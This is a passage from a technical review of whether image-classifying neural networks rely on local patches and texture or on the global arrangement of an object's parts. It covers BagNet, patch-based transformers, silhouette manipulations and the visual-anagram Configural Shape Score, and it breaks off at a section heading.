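The studies with squares and rectangles mostly tested a few older networks. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,038 models with 50 people on everyday objects from 12 categories. The study reduced each object's contours to separate elements, either short lines that followed the contour or dots with no direction. The dots are similar to Baker and colleagues' randomly turned lines, because in both cases the shape depends on where the elements are and not on their direction.

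With 35% of the elements present, people were right about half the time, where chance is 8.3%. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's second-to-last layer, using 120 similarly fragmented images for each condition. Even with this extra training, most models were barely above chance at 35%. Performance rose with the number of images in a model's original training set (r = 0.81), and the best models, trained on billions of images, approached human accuracy.

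Both people and models did better with lines than with dots, and models with more training data had a larger advantage for lines. Lonnqvist and colleagues interpret this advantage as a sign that a model joins the elements into contours. But a line, unlike a dot, also shows the local direction of the contour, so a model that collected fragments without joining them could benefit too. When the researchers trained small ResNets on ImageNet together with fragmented images, the networks' cue-conflict shape bias rose above that of a network trained on stylised images. Learning to use pieces of contour can evidently raise this score, whether or not the network also learns how they fit together.

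### Geometric shapes in recent networks

In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested recent convolutional networks and vision transformers on three tasks without retraining them. The first used 11 quadrilaterals, ranging from a square to an irregular figure. In an earlier experiment, 330 people had looked for the odd one out among nine shapes, and their speed and accuracy indicated how different each pair seemed to them. Pajot and colleagues correlated these perceived differences with the distances between the networks' activations for the same pairs.

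The best networks reached a correlation of almost 0.9 with human data, compared with 0.68 for a symbolic model that counts right angles, parallel sides and other regularities. Networks trained on the standard ImageNet did worse than the symbolic model, while those trained on about two billion captioned images did better. Training-set size predicted the match with people far better than architecture or the number of weights. This suggests that we shouldn't assume AlexNet's limits apply to networks in general.

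The match doesn't prove that the networks represent global shape, though. Parallel and equal sides are relations between distant parts of a figure, but a right angle is a local feature. Pajot and colleagues also chose the layer in each network that agreed best with people, which somewhat inflates the measured agreement. And the largest training sets may have included geometric diagrams much like the test figures.

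The second task used 68 more varied line figures. People memorised one and then picked it out from six. Pajot and colleagues tried to predict how long the choice took from how close the other five figures were to the memorised one in a network's activations. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with people's choice times. The correlation rose to 0.71 when they added the length of the shortest program that could draw the figure, so the network's distances did not fully capture how the figures were constructed.

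Only the third task used parts that are little help in identifying an object by themselves. It showed each of 24 subjects as a photograph, a line drawing and a composition of up to ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. A fish, for example, might be an ellipse and a triangle. The networks had to match pictures of the same subject across these formats, and Pajot and colleagues recorded the correct match's rank among all 24 candidates, ordered by similarity. The best network, a transformer trained on 1.7 billion images without labels, had an average rank of 2.2, compared with 12.5 for guessing. Pajot and colleagues assigned people a rank of 1 because they could recognise all the drawings.

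An average rank of 2.2 is hard to explain by texture, since the compositions have none of the photographs' surface detail. The arrangement of the shapes probably helped, but overall proportions or a distinctive part, such as a giraffe's long neck, could have helped too. The test included no drawings with the same ellipses and triangles in a different arrangement, so it can't show how much the network relied on arrangement.

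## Classifying ImageNet images from unordered small patches

A drawing made of ellipses and triangles contains both an object's parts and their arrangement, so a correct match doesn't show whether a network needed the arrangement. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a network that can't use the arrangement of distant parts, and measured how well it classified ordinary photographs. Its performance was close enough to that of the standard networks of the time that Brendel and Bethge suspected those networks work in a similar way.

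### Bags of visual words

BagNet is based on bag-of-features models, which predate deep learning. These models describe an image by how often each small feature occurs in it, ignoring where the features are. The name comes from text analysis, where a bag of words lists how often each word occurs in a document, regardless of order.

*Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) describes the usual procedure. It first selects many small regions from training images, either at conspicuous points such as corners or on a regular grid. A descriptor then turns each region into a list of numbers. The most popular descriptor, SIFT, divides the region into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in every cell, which gives 128 numbers. Next, a clustering algorithm groups similar descriptors,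 and each group becomes a "visual word". One word might represent a dark spot on a light background and another might represent parallel stripes. To describe a new image, the model assigns each region to the nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs. A classifier then predicts the object's class from these counts.

SIFT records the layout inside each region, so counts of visual words lose only the arrangement of the regions. Some models restored part of that arrangement with a spatial pyramid, which divides the image into quarters, divides each quarter again, and counts the words in every piece separately. According to Brendel and Bethge, bag-of-features models and their extensions reached up to 75% top-five accuracy on ImageNet.

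### How BagNet classifies an image

BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 filters. A 1 × 1 filter doesn't enlarge the receptive field. By varying how many 3 × 3 filters they kept, Brendel and Bethge limited the receptive field at the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, compared with 483 in an ordinary ResNet-50. They call the three versions BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33. Each one classifies an image in four steps:

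1. The convolutional layers turn every patch of the image into a list of 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier converts each list into evidence for each of the 1,000 classes. This gives one heatmap per class, with a value for every patch.
3. The network averages each heatmap to get the score for that class.
4. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

There are no visual words here, because the features are continuous numbers that the network learns for itself. If the image has N patches, xₚ is one of them, h(xₚ) is its list of features and w(c) holds the weights for class c, then

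score(c) = (1/N) Σₚ w(c) · h(xₚ)

A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the lists of features can't change the scores. (The classifier also adds a constant for each class, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Suppose, for example, that an image of the elephant-textured knife has only three patches, and that each patch has only two features, which measure how much it looks like a sharp point and how much like wrinkled skin. The evidence for "knife" is 2 × point − skin, and the evidence for "elephant" is 2 × skin:

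| Patch | Point | Skin | Evidence for "knife" | Evidence for "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tip of the blade | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| B, middle of the blade | 0 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| C, end of the handle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |

The softmax gives "elephant" a probability of about 94%. If the blade's tip were in the middle and the handle at the other end, the rows would swap and the averages would stay the same. The result is also the same whether the network averages before or after classifying. The average features are 1.67 and 2, and 2 × 1.67 − 2 is again 1.33.

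An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear classifier, so the same formula applies to it. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the final classifiers of standard ImageNet networks to each position before averaging and recovered evidence for several objects in the same scene. Shuffling the positions of the features before averaging would leave a ResNet-50's scores unchanged too. But each position's features in that network can depend on almost the whole image, so they may already reflect how the object's parts fit together, whereas in BagNet-33 they depend only on a square 33 pixels wide.

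Cutting up the photograph itself and rearranging the pieces can change BagNet's scores, because some of its overlapping patches then contain edges created by the cuts.

### Accuracy by patch size

Geirhos and colleagues compared the three BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50, both on ImageNet and on Stylized ImageNet. These are the top-five accuracies when each network was trained and tested on the same dataset:

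| Network | Patch as a share of the image | ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures are slightly higher, at 80.5% for BagNet-17, about AlexNet's level, and 87.6% for BagNet-33. VGG-16, one of the best-known networks of 2014, scored 90.1% in one of their tests. BagNet-33 was thus less than three points behind it, even though it can't relate an object's head to its legs.

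Top-five accuracy is a lenient measure, however, and the remaining gap is larger than it looks. ResNet-50 misses 7.1% of the images and BagNet-33 misses 12.4% to 13.6%, so ResNet-50 makes only slightly more than half as many errors. Its advantage must come from something BagNet-33 lacks, which could be larger parts, their arrangement or some other interaction between distant regions.

The gap between BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 grows from 6.5 points on ImageNet to 30.1 on Stylized ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that Stylized ImageNet forces a network to integrate information over long distances. The result shows that small patches are sufficient only for some datasets, and that the ResNet-50 architecture can learn to use more than such patches when they aren't enough. But any features wider than 33 pixels could account for the difference, so the network might need parts 80 pixels wide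 without needing a complete outline.

### Later patch-based models

Later work has combined small patches with newer training methods and architectures. Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, trained a ResNet-50, without labels, to produce similar features for patches from the same photograph. They then averaged the features of many patches and trained a linear probe on the averages. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which processes each patch separately and adds up their contributions to the answer. One version also merges neighbouring patches twice, in blocks of 2 × 2, so the patches grow from 8 to 32 pixels wide.

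*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removes less. An ordinary vision transformer adds a code for its position to each patch, because attention by itself takes no account of order. The paper trains a transformer called ViT-B without these codes. The patches still exchange information through attention, but the network treats them as an unordered set. Unlike the BagNet figures, these are top-one accuracies, which count only the highest-scoring class:

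| Model | Do distant patches interact? | ImageNet accuracy | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 32-pixel patches | No | 62% | 73.2% |
| HiT-B, no merging | Only through attention weights | 71.5% | 83.6% |
| HiT-B, with merging | Only through attention weights | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B without position codes | Yes | 81.2% | 82.8% |

HiT is less strict than BagNet. Its attention weights let one patch affect how much another counts, and it otherwise follows the ordinary transformer, including its position codes. Its accuracy is still at least 8.6 points below its counterpart's. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the loss to patches exchanging too little information. In a smaller HiT, replacing the simple merging with convolutions, which mix neighbouring patches more thoroughly, raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9% after the same amount of training.

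The transformer without position codes loses only 1.6 points. The models were trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that on ImageNet, being able to combine patches matters more than knowing where they are. Attention might still recover some of the arrangement from an unordered set by matching patches where a line continues from one to the next, as people often can with jigsaw pieces.

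Methods that use small patches can work well even on faces, which people are thought to recognise as wholes. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) decide whether two photographs show the same person by adding up similarity scores for patches. On images 112 pixels wide, their method was competitive with ordinary face-recognition networks when the patches were 28 pixels wide, and surpassed the best of them when the patches were 56 pixels wide. A method that adds up local scores can still use position, though, by comparing each patch with the one at the same place in the other photograph.

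### Patches that carry the evidence

Because BagNet's scores are averages, its heatmaps show exactly how much each patch contributed. In Brendel and Bethge's examples, most of the evidence lies along the edges of objects or on distinctive details such as the glowing borders of a carved pumpkin. For animals, eyes and legs matter, while the forest behind a deer contributes almost nothing.

Brendel and Bethge also searched the validation images for the patches with the most evidence for a given class. Some of these patches came from photographs of other classes, and they make many of the network's errors easy to understand:

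- Text on the cover identifies a book jacket, but T-shirts and websites have text too.
- Typewriter keys often count as evidence for a handheld computer.
- A beak identifies a flamingo, but a stork's beak looks similar.
- The place where a suit meets a neck identifies a groom, although many other classes include people in suits.
- Fingers against a greenish background identify a tench, a large fish that anglers like to hold up for the camera.

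A feature that helps a model classify an object need not be a property of the object. In ImageNet, for example, a patch of fingers is a good predictor of the tench class, even though it shows neither the fish's texture nor its shape.

Some patches that mislead BagNet-33 may also mislead ordinary networks such as VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge examined photographs that both networks misclassified. In one, the correct label was "cleaver" but both predicted "Granny Smith", and the patches with the most evidence for the apple were green edges of sliced cucumber. In another, the letters on a miniskirt led to "book jacket". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the two networks make a mistake for the same reason.

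BagNet-33 doesn't depend much on exactly how strong each patch's evidence is. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every value in the heatmaps with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 if it didn't, top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points at the best thresholds. The network then simply counted the patches that supported each class, much as the older models counted visual words.

### Small parts are not the same as texture

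A patch 33 pixels wide can contain small pieces of shape, such as an eye, a beak or the corner of a box. If an object is small in the photograph, the patch may contain most of it. BagNet's success therefore does not prove that texture is enough to classify ImageNet images.

Geirhos and colleagues define texture only by its uniform statistics, so a texture can contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a wall of bottles. Zebra stripes fit this definition, but a flamingo's beak doesn't, because the bird has only one, in a particular place. BagNet can use both features, since it only needs to detect them somewhere in the image. Its accuracy therefore shows that unordered local features are enough to classify many images, but not how much of that accuracy comes from texture.

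*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* also tested how much the layout inside patches matters by swapping pairs of pixels before dividing the images into patches. The swaps were the same for every image in training and testing. With 25,000 swaps, which moved nearly every pixel, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position codes, which hides the order of the patches but leaves their contents intact, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of small shapes, because the swaps also destroy fine texture and make it harder for the network to apply what it learns at one position to another.

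BagNets seem to rely heavily on the usual colour and texture of the small shapes they detect. When Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNet-33 on ImageNet and tested it on Stylized ImageNet, its top-five accuracy was only 4.2%, compared with 16.4% for ResNet-50. The unit counts in *Shape or Texture* also indicate that little in a BagNet's activations stays the same when the texture changes. A BagNet may therefore recognise a beak by its outline and colour together, and fail when a painting's brushstrokes replace the colour.

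### Comparing BagNets with ordinary networks

Brendel and Bethge used several tests to find out whether ordinary networks classify images as BagNets do. In the simplest, they correlated the BagNets' class scores with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. They point out that one can infer little from these correlations about how the networks arrive at their scores, since two accurate classifiers will agree on most photographs anyway.

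#### Texturised images

A bag-of-features model should still recognise an object after its features have moved. Brendel and Bethge tested whether VGG-16 can do this, using Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis method, which creates a new image with roughly the same feature statistics as the original but a different layout. VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on the new ones. Many of the new images are hard for people to recognise because the objects are broken into scattered pieces.

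This is good evidence that VGG-16 can often classify images without their overall layout, although its error rate doubled. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on very small features. The method matches statistics from the network's own hidden layers, so some of the success follows from the method itself. Units in VGG-16's upper layers also have receptive fields up to 212 pixels wide, so the scattered pieces may be much larger than BagNet's patches. Brendel and Bethge couldn't run the test on ResNets or DenseNets (a later family of deep convolutional networks) because the synthesis method doesn't work with them, for reasons that researchers didn't fully understand.

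#### Interactions between distant parts

In BagNet, hiding one patch has the same effect on the scores regardless of what the rest of the image shows. If patch B in the example contributed nothing, the average evidence for "elephant" would fall by 8/3, whether or not the blade's tip was visible. An image with five separate wheels and nothing else could give BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

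If ℓ is the score for a class, and the hidden regions are far enough apart that no patch touches two of them, BagNet satisfies

ℓ(image) − ℓ(all regions hidden) = Σᵢ [ℓ(image) − ℓ(only region i hidden)]

Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks follow this rule. They divided each image into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. Replacing them all hid about a quarter of the image. They then correlated the two sides of the equation across images. For VGG-16, the correlation was high for squares wider than about 30 pixels, so distant parts of the image hardly interacted. The deeper networks showed more interaction.

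A network can still depend on how parts are arranged even if hiding them reveals no interaction. Suppose a classifier compares the image with a fixed template of a knife, and gives 3 points for a blade on the left and 2 points for a handle on the right. Hiding the blade lowers the score by 3, hiding the handle lowers it by 2, and hiding both lowers it by 5, as BagNet's equation for hidden regions requires. But if the blade and handle change places, the classifier gives no points at all. Convolutional networks don't match fixed templates in such a simple way, but the example shows why a test that hides parts can't replace one that moves them.

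#### Errors and masking

Brendel and Bethge also compared accuracy class by class. Classes that were hard for BagNet-33 tended to be hard for ordinary networks. This could mean the networks use similar features, but some classes may be hard for any classifier, for example because their photographs are cluttered or their labels overlap.

The last test used BagNet's heatmaps to decide which parts of an image to hide from another network. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 squares, each 8 pixels wide, that had the most evidence according to a BagNet. Together they cover about 13% of the image. For comparison, they chose squares with four methods that calculate a region's importance from the tested network itself. The best of these was DeepLIFT. The table gives the average probability that remained for the class that had been the network's first choice, so a lower figure means that the masking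 removed more of what the network needed:

| Tested network | DeepLIFT | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 | 0.393 |

For all four networks, BagNet-17 was better than DeepLIFT at finding the squares that hurt classification most when covered, even though it had no access to the networks. This is the most impressive of the similarities. The regions that matter to BagNets clearly matter to ordinary networks too. But covering a deer's eyes and legs would also hurt a network that recognised the deer by the position of its eyes relative to its legs. The test therefore shows where the important information is, but can't show whether the network combines information from different regions.

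The deeper networks kept much more of their confidence than VGG-16 did. Brendel and Bethge interpret this and the stronger interactions as a sign that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships into account. The masking result may instead occur because deeper networks use more features, so losing a few affects them less. Under either explanation, VGG-16 resembles a BagNet most, and it's risky to assume the resemblance holds for later networks.

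### Sufficient features and used features

Brendel and Bethge argue that if small unordered features are enough for ImageNet, as BagNet's accuracy suggests, training on ImageNet puts little pressure on a network to learn anything more. Because of this, and because ordinary networks resemble BagNets in the tests above, they conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part". They also suggest that deep networks improved on the old bag-of-features models mostly through better tuning, not a different way of making decisions. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) makes a related claim, that ordinary training implicitly teaches convolutional networks to label individual patches.

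BagNet's accuracy shows that local features are sufficient for the task, but it doesn't show that standard networks use only local features. Training can add a second useful cue after the first. For example, texture was sufficient for the toy classifier that decides by s + t, but shape still contributed to every score.

Position codes add only 1.6 points to the accuracy of ViT-B, a vision transformer, when it trains with them from the start. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) found the same difference in a transformer trained without labels, which scored 76.5% with position codes and 74.9% without them. The paper compares the version without position codes to a bag of words and infers that the version with them hasn't made good use of position.

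In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four transformers trained with position codes and identified about 20 features in each that track a patch's row or column. Shuffling these features among the patches, while leaving the image unchanged, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points. So although a transformer can learn to classify nearly as well without position information, one trained with it depends on it heavily. Naseer and colleagues likewise found that a transformer without position codes is more robust to shuffled patches than one that has them.

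The drop of 24 to 31 points is enough to show that information barely needed for a task isn't necessarily barely used by the network. But it doesn't measure how much these transformers rely on object shape. Shuffling gives the network false positions instead of none, which may disrupt its classifications much as the sawtooth edges disrupted VGG-19's. The network may also use position mainly to relate neighbouring patches.

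### Scrambling features to test for spatial relations

Farahat and colleagues saw the same gap in the argument from BagNets and designed their feature-scrambling experiments to address it. Their base networks follow BagNet's principle, with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels wide. If convolutional networks only pool local evidence, adding a second network on top of a base network with small receptive fields should help little, and scrambling the positions of the features it receives shouldn't matter.

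Both predictions failed for sketches, where the second network greatly improved accuracy when the base network had small receptive fields. The improvement was fairly small on ImageNet and the animal photographs. The copies trained on a fixed scrambled order gained less, and on photographs they gained nothing. Farahat and colleagues also tried a second network made only of 1 × 1 filters, which is just as deep but can't combine features from different places. It helped only slightly, so the benefit came from combining features across space and not from the additional layers. Widening the 11-pixel network until it had as many weights as the 227-pixel one didn't close the gap between them either.

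These results are only indirect evidence about a standard ResNet-50, though. The second network was trained on frozen features from small patches, so its training strongly favored combining them. A network whose layers are all trained together might learn other solutions.

Farahat and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' internal representations. Using 400 images, they calculated how different each network's activations were for each pair of images, then measured how well the differences in a network with small receptive fields predicted those in the 227-pixel network. The prediction got worse as the receptive field shrank, and it was worst for sketches and best for the animal photographs. Within ImageNet, the 11-pixel network resembled the 227-pixel one less on the 20 classes most sensitive to scrambling than on the 20 least sensitive. For example, the 11-pixel network had similar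 activations for jacamars, bee-eaters and hummingbirds, which are birds that share colours and small features.

These differences suggest that how closely an ordinary ImageNet network works like a BagNet depends on the class. It may recognize a zebra in much the same way as a BagNet, but it probably uses larger structures to recognize a water tower. Averages over all 1,000 classes, such as BagNet-33's 87.6%, don't show this variation.

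Farahat and colleagues prefer to describe networks by the size of their features, because the distinction between local and global only partly matches the one between texture and shape; a dog's nose, for example, is a local feature but also a shape. They also searched for the smallest part of each image that a network could recognise. They cropped the image to 75% of its height and width from each corner, enlarged the crops to full size, and repeated this with every crop that the network still classified correctly. After five rounds, a crop shows a piece of the original image about 53 pixels wide, out of 224.

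The 227-pixel network could usually recognise an object from a smaller piece than the 11-pixel network could. It could recognise a zebra from its face or some of its stripes, whereas the 11-pixel network needed more of the animal, especially in sketches. Enlarging the crops puts small receptive fields at a disadvantage, since each one then covers even less of the object. But the result fits Farahat and colleagues' view that wide receptive fields help a network detect larger and more distinctive parts, which may let it recognise an object without the rest of the outline.

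## Recognising objects when only the arrangement of parts changes

A network that recognises a zebra from part of its flank may also use the way the animal's parts fit together. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show whether it does, because the parts and their arrangement always belong to the same object. The direct test is to rearrange the parts without altering them and see whether the network's answer changes.

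Suppose that images x and x′ contain the same patches in different orders. A classifier f that treats each image as an unordered collection of patches must give f(x) = f(x′). If a network labels the two images differently, its output depends on something besides the patches, which could be their arrangement or the new edges where moved patches meet. If the label stays the same, the arrangement may not affect the output, or there may be no better label, as with the scrambled violin of 2018, for which "violin" was still the best label available. Ideally, then, the rearranged image has few new edges and a different correct label from the original.

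### Animal silhouettes with one half reversed

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, used silhouettes of animals, which are harder to identify from fragments than hammers and violins. They cut each silhouette along a horizontal line and flipped the lower half from left to right. For the "Frankenstein" version, they realigned the halves into a single figure, so a bear's head might face left while its feet pointed right. This change keeps almost all of the contour, though the lower half is mirrored, and adds new joins only where the halves meet. A second version left the animal in fragments.

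According to *MindSet*, people recognised far fewer animals in both altered versions, while networks did about as well on the Frankenstein silhouettes as on whole ones. This was also true of networks trained to have a shape bias, and attempts to train networks to use global shape failed. The news site AZoLifeSciences reports in *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) that making the networks' training and architecture more brain-like didn't help either. None of the networks could accurately predict people's answers from trial to trial. Elder speculates that networks would need training on a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

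This is better evidence than the scrambled silhouettes of 2018, but the reversal changes only the relation between the upper and lower halves. A network could use the arrangement of head, neck and back and do equally well on both versions. ImageNet training also usually mirrors photographs at random, which trains a network to treat a leg pointing left and a leg pointing right as equivalent. Reversing half of a symmetrical outline, such as a turtle seen from above, leaves the outline unchanged.

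A later study by the same group changed animal outlines more gradually. It described each contour as a sum of circular motions, each with an amplitude and a phase. The amplitude gives the amount of detail at one scale, and the phase determines where along the contour that detail falls. Baker and colleagues either removed the finer terms or kept their amplitudes and randomised their phases, then asked 68 people and three networks to name the silhouettes. People did slightly worse with randomised detail than with none, but the networks did significantly better. Part of the networks' gain came from the outlines looking less unnaturally smooth, since detail with uninformative amplitudes also helped. But the two transformers did better still with the original amplitudes, so they could evidently use the amount of detail at each scale without information about where it belonged, much as a bag-of-features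 model uses counts of visual words.

### Learning relations between shapes

In their 2023 paper on configural relations, Baker and colleagues asked whether networks' insensitivity to global shape was part of a more general difficulty with relations. They took AlexNet and ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, and retrained them on three tasks. People learned these tasks from relatively few examples and easily generalised to new figures.

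In one task, AlexNet had to decide whether two irregular closed shapes were the same. Baker and colleagues made 20,000 training images from only 20 shapes, in random sizes and positions. With only its last layer retrained, AlexNet reached 54.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The abstract gives 82.2% for this kind of retraining, but that figure is probably for the version with all layers retrained. Accuracy on new shapes was near chance.

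Another task was to tell whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed figure surrounded by stray pieces of contour. Retraining only the last layer again gave chance performance. Retraining every layer gave 74% accuracy, which fell to about 66% on new kinds of figure, and follow-up tests indicated that even these fully retrained networks weren't using enclosure. The last task was to tell whether a polygon containing a dot had more sides than a second polygon without one. Networks with all layers retrained learned this for polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance on those with six to ten.

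Baker and colleagues attribute these failures to convolution, which computes weighted sums of particular values in a small neighbourhood. A relation such as "same shape" does not depend on those particular values. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks require more than recognising an object by the arrangement of its parts. A network could represent how a bear's parts are arranged and still be unable to compare the sides of two polygons. The networks were also old by 2023, and newer ones might do better.

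### Finding the intact image among scrambled ones

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, used a task that avoids the problem of naming a scrambled object: picking the odd one out from a photograph and two scrambled versions of it. They scrambled 2,400 ImageNet photographs with Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis, which roughly preserves local detail but randomises the layout.

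For a network, they recorded the final-layer activations F for the three images and calculated how far each image was, on average, from the other two:

D(i) = ½ Σ [1 − cos(F(i), F(j))], summed over the other two images j

The network's choice is the image with the largest D, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Thirty-two people did the same task, seeing the three images for 800 milliseconds. After every ten ordinary trials, they saw two intact photographs, mirror images of each other, and one scrambled image. The scrambled image was the correct choice in these trials, so people couldn't succeed by always looking for the natural photograph.

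| | Odd one out | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet | 52.6% | 81.4% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 70.9% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| ViT-L, supervised | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 74.9% | – |
| ViT-B, masked autoencoder | 93.7% | – |

(The shape biases for people and for the stylised network come from the earlier cue-conflict studies. DINO and the masked autoencoder learn without labels, so they have no classifier to test for shape bias. DINO learns to match its outputs for different crops of a photograph, and a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches.)

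The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images has by far the highest shape bias of the networks in the table and the lowest odd-one-out score. But when Wen and colleagues added stylised images to ordinary ImageNet, accuracy on stylised images doubled from 26.1% to 52.2%, and the odd-one-out score rose slightly, from 69.4% to 73.3%. They also trained a ResNet-50 to put scrambled images into separate classes. It scored 98.6% on the odd-one-out task but only 24.9% on stylised images. A network trained in both ways did well on both tests. This supports their conclusion that classifying objects despite a change of texture and detecting a change of layout are largely separate abilities.

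The odd-one-out score may not measure the perception of global shape. Texture synthesis leaves traces in both scrambled images, and a network that detects them can pick out the photograph without knowing how its parts fit together. This might explain why the network trained on similar synthetic images scored 98.6%, and perhaps also why the masked autoencoder, which learns to reproduce pixels, did better than people. The score could also be too low for a network that represents the layout but gives it too little weight in its final activations to affect the distances.

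Other evidence suggests that masked autoencoders represent more than local detail. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, found that activations in one such network distinguished figure from background in a Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three notched discs suggest a triangle that isn't drawn. The effect disappeared when the notches didn't line up. Further training to classify images substantially worsened scores on their new version of the odd-one-out test.

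*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (October 2026) examines how a masked autoencoder fills in the hidden part of a simple figure. In one test, an arm of a cross is hidden. Continuing the visible edge gives a straight boundary, while matching the opposite side gives another arm. The original network's completion was closer to the arm. After further training on texforms (texture-like images), its completion was much closer to the straight boundary, with a squared error of 0.0074 against 0.2468 for the arm. With a lobed figure, the original network's bias towards symmetry was weaker. The same architecture can therefore follow local or global structure, depending on its training images.

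### Two animals from the same sixteen squares

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) use images whose pieces can be rearranged to show a different object. Sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A classifier that ignores the arrangement must give both images the same label, so it can label at most one correctly.

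The researchers made the images with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text description. For each pair of animals, the method repeats the following steps:

1. The model estimates the noise in the current image, given a description of a wolf.
2. The method rearranges the image's squares and the model estimates the noise again, given a description of an elephant.
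3. The method puts the squares of the second estimate back in their original order and adds the two estimates together.
4. It uses this sum to remove a little noise from the image.

The result has to work as both animals, because both descriptions influence every step. Each finished image is 256 pixels wide and consists of a 4 × 4 grid of squares 64 pixels wide. Each description specifies a painting of the animal with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so fur and skin do little to identify the animal.

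There are nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The main dataset has 72 pairs of images. If xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the two images in pair i, and yᵢ and yᵢ′ are their correct labels, the Configural Shape Score (CSS) is

CSS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

where the bracket counts 1 if both labels are right and 0 otherwise. A network that guesses gets both right once in 81 pairs, or 1.2% of the time. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

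### Scores of 86 networks

The researchers tested 86 trained networks, from AlexNet to large transformers. These results show the range:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
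| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |

SigLIP learns to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 is a later version of DINO. The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognises both animals in more than three times as many pairs. The best networks approach the score of human participants, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds and chose among nine icons.

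In 2018, Baker and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained for object recognition "do not appear to represent global shape at all". The anagram results show that this isn't true of all current networks. But SigLIP and DINOv2 are transformers that learned without object labels, so their results don't overturn the finding for the networks Baker and colleagues described. A standard ResNet-50 scores only 16.67%. That is still 12 correct pairs, and guessing would get about one, so "at all" may be too strong for ResNet-50 as well.

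The SigLIP comparison is imperfectly controlled, because SigLIP's answers came from comparing each image with text prompts, while the supervised network's came from ImageNet classes grouped into the nine categories. Some groups are broad, such as "tiger", which covers eight classes of wild cats. But DINOv2's answers also came from an ImageNet classifier, and it still scored far higher than the supervised transformer, so the method of answering is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

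### High shape bias with little change in configural score

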